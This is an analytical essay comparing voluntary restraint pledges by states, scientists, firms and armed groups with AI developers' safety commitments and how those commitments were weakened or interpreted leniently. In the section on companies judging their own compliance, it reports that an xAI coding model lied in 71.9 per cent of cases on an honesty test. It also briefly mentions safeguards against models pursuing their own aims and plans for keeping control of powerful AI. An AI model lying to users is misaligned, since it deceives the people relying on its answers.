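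The 38 states are about a fifth of the UN's membership, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm usually needs before it spreads by itself. The absence of three critical states matters more. Russia, China and India are the only countries besides the United States known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and pledges by states such as Luxembourg or Malta do not make up for their absence. Some of the other pledges do have substance. Japan's navy, for example, has interceptors of the same family that the United States used against a satellite in 2008, so Japan gave up a test it could probably have carried out.

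Russia and China say they want a binding treaty against placing weapons in space. They object to a pledge that restricts ground-launched missiles but not American missile defences. They grew more suspicious in 2025, when Trump ordered a missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. Raju (2026) notes in *Space security governance* that those interceptors could double as anti-satellite weapons. The United States replies that the treaty Russia and China propose has no adequate definition of a weapon and no reliable verification. The Lowy Institute thinks each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little it values.

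The United States has not withdrawn its pledge, but it has stopped promoting it. In July 2026 an American delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and none mentioned the pledge. Congress could make the pledge law without waiting for Russia or China. In 1985 it barred tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them. Two resolutions in Congress supporting the UN vote lapsed at the end of 2022, and no member appears to have introduced a binding bill since.

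### Those who had tested and those who could not

The two moratoria can be compared using the six conditions that should help voluntary restraint become law.

| Condition | Nuclear tests | Destructive anti-satellite missile tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clear content | Clear for large explosions, uncertain near zero yield | Clear |
| Low cost of restraint | Low for the United States, perhaps higher for China, which has tested far less | Fairly low, since other kinds of test remain possible |
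| Visible breaches | Yes above about 500 tonnes, often not below | Yes, because of the debris |
| Participation by those able to do the thing | All five recognised nuclear powers, India and Pakistan | The United States, but not Russia, China or India |
| Repeated reaffirmation | Frequent, usually as a voluntary policy | Little from the United States since 2022 |
| Uptake by an institution | A monitoring organisation, and a treaty not yet in force | A UN resolution without any monitoring body |

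The anti-satellite pledge is a weaker norm than the nuclear moratoria, even though it is clearer and a breach would be easier to see. This suggests that clarity and visibility matter less than having the right participants. When the nuclear powers stopped testing, they gave up something they had done for decades, about 40 times a year between them, and a change that large is hard to attribute to chance. China had tested only weeks before it signed the treaty, so other governments learned much more from its signature than from that of a country without a weapons programme.

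The lack of a known destructive anti-satellite missile test since November 2021 is much weaker evidence. These tests were always rare. More than eleven years passed between the American test in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019, even though no state had pledged to refrain, so five years without a test could easily have happened without any pledges. Russia, China and India have not said they are refraining on purpose, so their inaction cannot serve as evidence of a legal duty either.

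The nuclear record also suggests that states may be more willing to accept a ban once they have done the testing they need. France and China each finished a series of tests before accepting a permanent ban, and North Korea's leader claimed to have learned all he needed. States that have mastered a technology give up less by stopping, and they gain if a ban prevents others from catching up. If Russia, China and India come to see satellite-destroying missiles the same way, they may agree to stop testing them. More pledges from countries without such missiles are unlikely to persuade them.

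## Pledges by scientists, firms and armed groups before AI

The satellite companies' statement does not count as state practice under Conclusion 4(3) of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions. The same rule applies to NGOs, private individuals and armed groups, although their conduct may be relevant when lawyers assess the practice that does count.

Private conduct can prompt governments to act, or it can provide a record of what they did and believed. If chemical companies promise to warn their neighbours about leaks and parliament later makes such warnings compulsory, the statute is state practice but the promise is not. Parliament may still have passed the statute only because the companies had shown that the warnings were workable.

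### Armed groups as lawmakers

Armed groups are a difficult case for the rule that only governments make the law of war, because most wars now take place inside states and that law binds rebels too. Roberts and Sivakumaran (2012) argue in *Lawmaking by nonstate actors* that armed groups should have a "limited role" in creating it.

Those who think armed groups' practice should count towards customary law usually appeal to legitimacy and compliance, according to Liang, in *The Practice of Non-state Armed Groups and the Formation of Customary International Humanitarian Law*. They argue that custom draws its authority from the conduct and beliefs of those it binds, so a custom that binds rebels should take account of what rebels do. They also point out that rebel movements in Colombia, El Salvador and Vietnam refused to accept rules they had no part in making, and that such groups might respect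 the rules more if they felt some ownership of them. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that armed groups' practice had been instrumental in forming the customary rules at issue, and a UN commission on Darfur took a similar view in 2005. The tribunal's later judgments, however, tended to return to the practice of states.

Liang doubts both arguments. If being bound by a rule were enough to earn a say in making it, every individual bound by international law would deserve a say too. As for compliance, Geneva Call, an organisation that negotiates with armed groups, reported that no group had ever rejected humanitarian standards because others had written them. Rebel groups also tend not to last, so later groups could complain that earlier ones had shaped the rules without consulting them.

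Counting armed groups' conduct as practice would also mean counting atrocities, such as a group shooting its prisoners. Roberts and Sivakumaran would therefore not let armed groups alone create or undermine a custom, and would give states' practice more weight. Liang thinks this is hard to reconcile with the appeal to legitimacy, since states could again settle the rules without the rebels' agreement. These limits also bring the proposal fairly close to the Commission's position, because rebels' conduct would change little unless states' practice supported the same rule.

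Historians can still find that rebels influenced the law. Van Dijk (2026), in *Recently published*, a post about his research on the Algerian War, treats armed groups as makers of norms. This is consistent with Conclusion 4(3), which concerns whose conduct counts as practice, not who first had the idea.

Companies have a weaker claim to a lawmaking role than rebels do. The law of war binds rebels directly, while most international rules apply to companies only through the governments that regulate them.

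### Landmines and Geneva Call

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, but only states can join it. This left a large gap, because more armed groups than government forces had used such mines in the years before 2011, according to *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011). Bongard and Somer both worked for Geneva Call, which campaigners for the treaty founded to close that gap. Geneva Call offers armed groups their own document to sign, the Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders usually sign it in the room in Geneva's city hall where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864.

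Geneva Call's (2023) standard text is stricter than most voluntary pledges. An armed group that signs it gives up using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", including improvised devices that the victim sets off. The group promises to discipline fighters who disobey, to admit inspectors and to provide information. It also accepts that Geneva Call may publicise its failures to comply.

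Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* describes the deeds as unilateral declarations in law. But the Commission's Guiding Principles cover only states, so they cannot make a deed binding on a rebel group. Under a clause in the deed, signing does not change the group's legal status. Without that clause, governments would probably object that Geneva Call was giving their enemies a form of recognition.

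In October 2001, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army became the first group to sign Geneva Call's landmine deed. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, reports that 50 groups from 10 countries had signed by the end of 2014. The Colombian guerrilla movement FARC had not signed, although Geneva Call had been asking it to since 2006.

Gleditsch and colleagues report that, in the period up to 2009, 36 of 41 signatory groups signed before their government had joined the Ottawa treaty. They suggest that a group's signature can put pressure on its government, which looks worse if it stays outside a ban that its enemies have accepted. Sudan joined the treaty two years after the rebels signed, which would be an example of the indirect influence that the Commission allows. But 17 of those 36 groups were in Somalia, which hardly had a national government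 that could be pressured in this way.

Geneva Call itself checks whether armed groups keep their pledges. International treaties had provided little monitoring of rebels. The enquiry procedure in the Geneva Conventions dates from 1929, but by 2011 no one had ever used it, probably because it requires the warring parties' consent. Geneva Call made its first verification visit in 2002, to examine the Moro Islamic Liberation Front's compliance in the Philippines. Geneva Call's *About us* reports that by January 2019 the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed 20,493 mines. Their destruction is good evidence that the group gave something up, because it cannot use those mines again.

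Geneva Call can do little to a group that breaks its word except talk to it and expose it. Geneva Call's *Individual Self Reflection 2020 on World Humanitarian* (2020) describes how it raised reports that one signatory of its deeds had recruited children. The group investigated and returned some of the children. A movement that hopes to govern one day may care about exposure, but a group that wants no outside approval has no reason to.

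It is hard to measure whether signing changes behaviour. The Sudanese rebels had already stopped using mines when they signed, so the deed did not cause that. But Geneva Call tends to approach groups that do use mines, which could make its signatories look worse than other groups. Gleditsch and colleagues modelled the decision to sign along with the later use of mines, and found that the deed did restrain armed groups. The effect appeared only after they had accounted for which groups chose to sign, so the finding depends on their model describing that choice correctly. Governments that joined the Ottawa treaty seemed at first to use fewer mines, but the difference disappeared once the model included the armed groups' decisions.

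The deed has not made restraint normal among armed groups in general. Landmine Monitor, a watchdog, found that armed groups in at least five places had used mines in 2023 and 2024, according to TRT World's *UN chief Guterres, Pope Francis call for end of anti-personnel land mines*. In 2025 both the army and armed groups in Myanmar were using more of them, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025). GICHD (2025), a demining centre in Geneva, regretted that by July 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine had decided to leave the Ottawa treaty. Armed groups that Geneva Call asks to give up mines can now cite these decisions in response.

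### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into a form that bacteria could copy. Berg's group also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

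The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody inspected laboratories during it. It ended when some 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would continue to avoid a few experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

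Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed the pause, and no breach is known. But he had organised it, and no one has measured compliance as researchers later did for chemical emissions and forest loss. The pause was also easy to keep because few laboratories had the technique, their leaders mostly knew one another, and a scientist who waited lost only a few months. Asilomar suggests that a small profession can stop briefly while it writes rules, but it is weaker evidence that one could give up valuable research for years.

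The rules on recombinant DNA research lasted because a funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), adopted them. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to review the experiments. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without the necessary approval, and the NIH withdrew part of his funding.

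A private company that took no federal money could ignore the NIH guidelines. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered industry, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the guidelines into a 1977 ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city. Elsewhere, most companies said they would comply voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as experiments continued without the accidents that scientists had feared.

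### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Every member had to accept its principles and follow codes on pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and other matters. In the early years members assessed their own progress, no outside audit was required, and the programme had no explicit penalty for ignoring the codes.

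King and Lenox (2000) tested the result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants report their emissions each year. Emissions vary with a plant's size and industry, so they estimated what each plant would normally emit given both, weighting chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each company's record with that estimate to see whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than non-members.

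They found no sign that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than expected had also been more likely to join. The whole industry was cutting its emissions at the time, so an association that reported only its own members' progress could have made the programme look successful.

The study could have missed some benefits because plants reported their own emissions and non-members may have copied good practices from members. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent. In a separate study, though, they found that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. Perhaps companies took the safety codes more seriously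 because an explosion can destroy the owner's plant, while much of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on its neighbours.

The association later required independent auditors to certify members' management systems. That made it harder to join and do nothing, but an auditor can approve a company's procedures without finding that its emissions have fallen.

### The Amazon soy moratorium

In April 2006 Greenpeace published a report that traced soy from cleared rainforest to European chicken farms and McDonald's restaurants. McDonald's and other European buyers pressed their suppliers to act. On 24 July the two associations representing Brazil's main soy traders promised that their members would not buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after that date. The members handled about 90 per cent of the region's soy. They renewed the promise several times, made it indefinite in 2016, and moved the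 cutoff to July 2008 to match Brazil's new forest law.

Traders and environmental groups supervised the moratorium together, and the government later joined them. Satellites showed which farms were growing soy on newly cleared land, and the traders refused to buy from farms on the resulting list. These farmers had promised nothing, but they faced the penalty because almost every large buyer in the region had made the same commitment.

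*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) found that nearly 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the figure was about 1 per cent. In the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the moratorium did not cover, farmers kept converting natural vegetation to soy. But a farmer could obey the rule by planting soy on old pasture and clearing forest for cattle, so this fall does not prove that more forest survived.

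Heilmayr and colleagues addressed this in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020) by measuring all forest loss. Brazil had also tightened enforcement of its forest laws in these years, which should have protected land whether or not it was good for soy. To separate the moratorium's effect from that of enforcement, they compared land suited to soy with land that was not, before and after 2006, in both the Amazon and the Cerrado. They estimated that the moratorium saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first decade, with a margin of error of 9,000. They concluded that the traders had depended on the government's satellite monitoring and its register of rural properties.

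### Who could punish a breach

The soy moratorium combined frequent outside monitoring with a penalty that farmers could not easily avoid. The other pledges lacked one or both. Geneva Call had inspectors but could threaten only bad publicity. The NIH could take away a scientist's grant but could not penalize private companies that way. Responsible Care had neither outside checks nor a regular penalty in the years that King and Lenox studied.

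The trade association behind Responsible Care could have enforced its pledge by expelling members. Heavy polluters were especially likely to join, which suggests that they would have minded losing their membership. But the association depended on members' fees and represented the industry in Washington, so it had reasons to keep large companies in. European food companies had no such conflict when they put pressure on the soy traders, because they could buy elsewhere and their own customers were complaining.

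### When joint restraint looks like a cartel

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on what they will buy, sell or produce. A promise among traders not to buy certain soy is such an agreement, whatever its purpose. Brazilian farmers also complained that the traders refused soy even from land that had been cleared legally. National law lets a landowner in the Amazon forest clear up to a fifth of a property.

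In August 2025, investigators at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against the two associations and about 30 companies and ordered them to suspend the moratorium. The investigators argued that competitors were jointly setting purchasing conditions and sharing commercially sensitive information. A federal judge blocked the order within days. CADE's tribunal then postponed the suspension until January 2026, and in November 2025 a Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, froze the proceedings.

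The traders' association, ABIOVE, nevertheless announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the moratorium. The immediate cause seems to have been a law in Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-growing state, that took effect that month and denied tax breaks to companies that joined agreements stricter than national environmental law. Individual traders can still refuse soy from cleared land, but a farmer turned away by one can now look for another buyer.

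Competition authorities elsewhere have sometimes allowed rivals to agree to restrain themselves. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers, who held more than 90 per cent of the European market, to stop selling their least efficient models. It accepted that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised to a higher welfare standard. Its survey found that shoppers would pay an extra 82 cents a kilogram for the improvements, but the improvements would cost €1.46 a kilogram.

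American courts have been less receptive to arguments from safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on price competition among its members. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept a defence that competition itself was harmful. Other joint safety standards can still be legal. The engineers' rule interfered directly with prices, and American courts often weigh a standard's benefits against its effect on competition.

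The features that make a joint pledge effective can also make it legally risky. The soy moratorium worked partly because nearly every large buyer joined and used a common list of excluded farms. CADE's investigators objected to much the same features. The risk is lower if rivals decide separately whether to follow a published standard, or if a public body sets and enforces the rule, as the NIH did in 1976.

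## What AI developers have pledged and what they have done

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted a list of voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House had sought these later signatures too, so the later companies were not simply copying the first seven.

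### The White House commitments of 2023

The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. Companies would attack their own models to look for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with help from outside experts. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. They would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They would study the risks to society and develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

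Some of these promises are specific enough to check. For example, companies promise to limit access to their model weights to "those whose job function requires it". But they also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break that promise. If a state had made it, a court would probably find it too vague to be legally binding.

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to those above a certain level of capability. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that stayed behind the leaders might never have had to test anything. The September text covered models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This included developers with weaker models, but it still let a company release a model slightly less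 capable than its best one without the promised red-teaming.

The companies also "intend" to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify which country's regulations would count, or who would decide whether they covered the same issues.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If Anthropic could not introduce them in time, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces this passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

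OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged both. The dates are consistent with this, but the companies also faced outside pressure. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of these policies and pitch it in 2023. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, he and METR were norm entrepreneurs. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before it hosted a summit on AI in November 2023.

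In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set out the level at which a model's risks became intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

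This was a much stronger promise than any in the White House text. But each company set its own thresholds and decided whether a model had reached them. Companies could also change their approach as the science developed, as long as they publicly explained why.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to red-team their models, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models could do. The resemblance to the earlier pledges suggests that the ideas had spread, but it does not mean that the companies had accepted the Seoul commitments, because they signed a separate text.

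Frameworks continued to spread after the Paris summit. The International AI Safety Report 2026 counted 12 companies that had published or updated one in 2025, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Gallagher adds that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft that was mostly placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late.

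### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues assessed how far companies had kept the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, then looked for evidence in each company's own publications. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

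| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal testing; external testing; coverage of all the listed risks | 35% |
| Information sharing | With companies; with governments; joining a forum; a forum that shares information on risks | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Cybersecurity; detection of insider threats; limits on staff access | 17% or 23% |
| Reports from outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes; AI systems included in existing bug bounties | 34% |
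| Marking AI-generated content | Audio; images and video; tools to identify the company's own content; work on industry standards | 92% |
| Public reporting | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; safety evaluations; societal risks; adversarial testing | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Empowering safety teams; safety research; privacy; protecting children | 55% |
| Helping with society's problems | Research on major challenges; education and training; helping citizens understand AI | 35% |

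OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, IBM 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI scored 37, and Apple came last with 13. The paper gives two different scores for Scale AI, 37 and 40, and for Palantir, 37 and 47. The companies averaged about 53 per cent.

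The uncertainty about Palantir also explains why there are two averages for weight security. In the text, Palantir is one of 11 companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17 per cent. In the detailed tables, Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent. Either way, most companies had published no evidence that they protected their weights as promised.

The 92 per cent score for marking AI-generated content overstates how well the companies kept this promise. Half of them did not make models that produce sound or images, and they received points because the promise did not apply to them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 per cent.

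A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with good security may have sensible reasons to keep the details secret. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model, even though the commitments might not have covered it. They were generous in other ways, such as giving Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

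Companies that signed earlier did better. The first seven averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the study's cut-off date, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other companies.

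None of this shows that signing changed what a company did, because the study did not score companies that had never signed or compare the signatories' conduct before and after 2023. AI safety had no public register like the one King and Lenox used to make such comparisons for Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report, perhaps after six months, what they have done about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

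### The index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers practices well beyond the White House commitments. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

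| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. Apart from risk assessment, the other three areas are current harms, governance and information sharing.

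According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published safety framework. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025 and were more than a year late. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework either, but they were not among the 16 companies that signed in Seoul.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some made their restraint depend on what competitors did. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

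Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Its views could well have affected the grades, since reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator and their individual grades are confidential. Those views matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check it by comparing a company's old policy with its new one.

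Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and three of them received an F overall. Their grades may partly reflect how little they disclosed. The grades would still be useful, since outsiders cannot rely on safety measures they have no way to check. But the index, like the study of the White House commitments, may give low scores to companies that take safety measures without disclosing them.

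Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. The company publishes its model weights, and its customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral's objection is fair for any indicator that assumes the developer controls how people use its model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a full safety framework, which an open developer can write as easily as a closed one.

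### Companies that judge their own compliance

Gallagher describes several cases in which companies appeared to depart from their published frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity risk. Critics said OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that rating in case the model pursued aims of its own. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

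The same month, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, then added that Google had done further evaluations. A week later Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on it.

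In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. It said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding, although its framework apparently made no such exception. A later model lied 49 per cent of the time, just under the limit.

The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and the companies dispute its interpretation. In the OpenAI case, at least, the dispute was over what a published sentence meant. When states disagree about a declaration, other governments can protest and a court can sometimes interpret it. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or xAI has the authority to settle such a dispute before a model is released. A developer can therefore make a strict promise and later interpret it leniently.

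### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and removed its unilateral promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, traces the promise from the first version through version 2.2. Anthropic had already made smaller changes to the policy. In May 2025, for instance, it narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model.

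Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

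In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

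In effect, Anthropic replaced a pledge about its own conduct with a moratorium that depends on what its rivals do. An advantage is that a rival that wants Anthropic to slow down now has a reason to take precautions and show that it has done so. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, and competitors rarely reveal enough to provide "strong evidence" of their safety. If every developer adopted the same conditions, each could truthfully say that the conditions had not been met, and none would pause.

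Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the careful developer would lose influence and the world might become less safe. It said that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It also thought some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which had reported that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

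Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had reached a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Nine months later, after helping to fund a laboratory trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. This made it difficult to persuade other companies or governments to act.

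Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and pushed for the change, also argues that a strict promise to pause created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but he expected it to grow. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without something close to a pause, which might last for years.

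The critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable. Oliver Habryka, who has followed Anthropic's commitments closely, thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz agreed and gave the company credit for announcing the change before reaching the higher thresholds. But he worried that Anthropic could now use its competitors' behaviour to excuse almost any risk, and that other companies would be less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

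### Whether the withdrawal was arbitrary

A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. To judge whether a revocation is arbitrary, the International Law Commission says to consider the declaration's terms, other parties' reliance on it and any fundamental change of circumstances. These rules do not apply to Anthropic, but by analogy they help to separate the stronger complaints about the withdrawal from the weaker ones.

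The terms mostly favour Anthropic. Karnofsky points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Version 2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a danger threshold without adequate safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to that risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

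Anthropic did not rely on that clause in February. By its own account the situation it feared had not arisen, and the new policy lets it reach a threshold before anyone else. Its general power to revise the policy probably covered the change, because Anthropic had called the policy a living document and followed its own procedure for amending it. A critic could object that a narrow exception for emergencies would have been pointless if the company could remove the whole promise at any time. And if the general power did cover the change, the earlier text was, as Habryka says, hardly a commitment.

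The critics' best argument is that people relied on the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter says that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true, but he is surprised by how few specific examples anyone has given. He also takes responsibility on Anthropic's behalf for the impression that it had bound itself.

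If someone had turned down another job because a senior Anthropic employee assured them that the company would pause, they would have relied on that assurance to their detriment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have a weaker complaint. They may have adopted frameworks because Anthropic had one, but they later weakened their own promises, and Anthropic's withdrawal probably did them little harm.

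Anthropic's weakest justification is a fundamental change of circumstances. The company cites a political climate hostile to regulation, but Karnofsky says this was not a recent discovery and did not prompt the revision. Competition was not a surprise either, because METR discussed in 2023 what should happen if careful developers slowed down and others rushed ahead. The difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities was more of a surprise, but it still resembles a mistake in the original design more than a change in the world. Karnofsky describes the revision mainly as learning from design flaws.

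The withdrawal would probably not count as arbitrary, because Anthropic had kept the right to revise its policy. The company may still have broken an informal norm. By the time of the change, many people had come to expect a developer with a published red line to stop when it reached that line. They criticized the change and trusted Anthropic's later promises less.

Anthropic lists further revisions to the policy dated 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

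### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

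OpenAI's response is an unusually clear example of one developer copying another's pledge, because Altman made the same promise as Amodei and said it was the same. The promise was also fairly easy to copy. Outside evaluators may embarrass and delay a company, but it can keep training models while they work, and it loses little ground if its main rival accepts them too. A unilateral pause would set a company back much further, and Anthropic's removal of its own pause pledge shows how hard such a promise is to keep.

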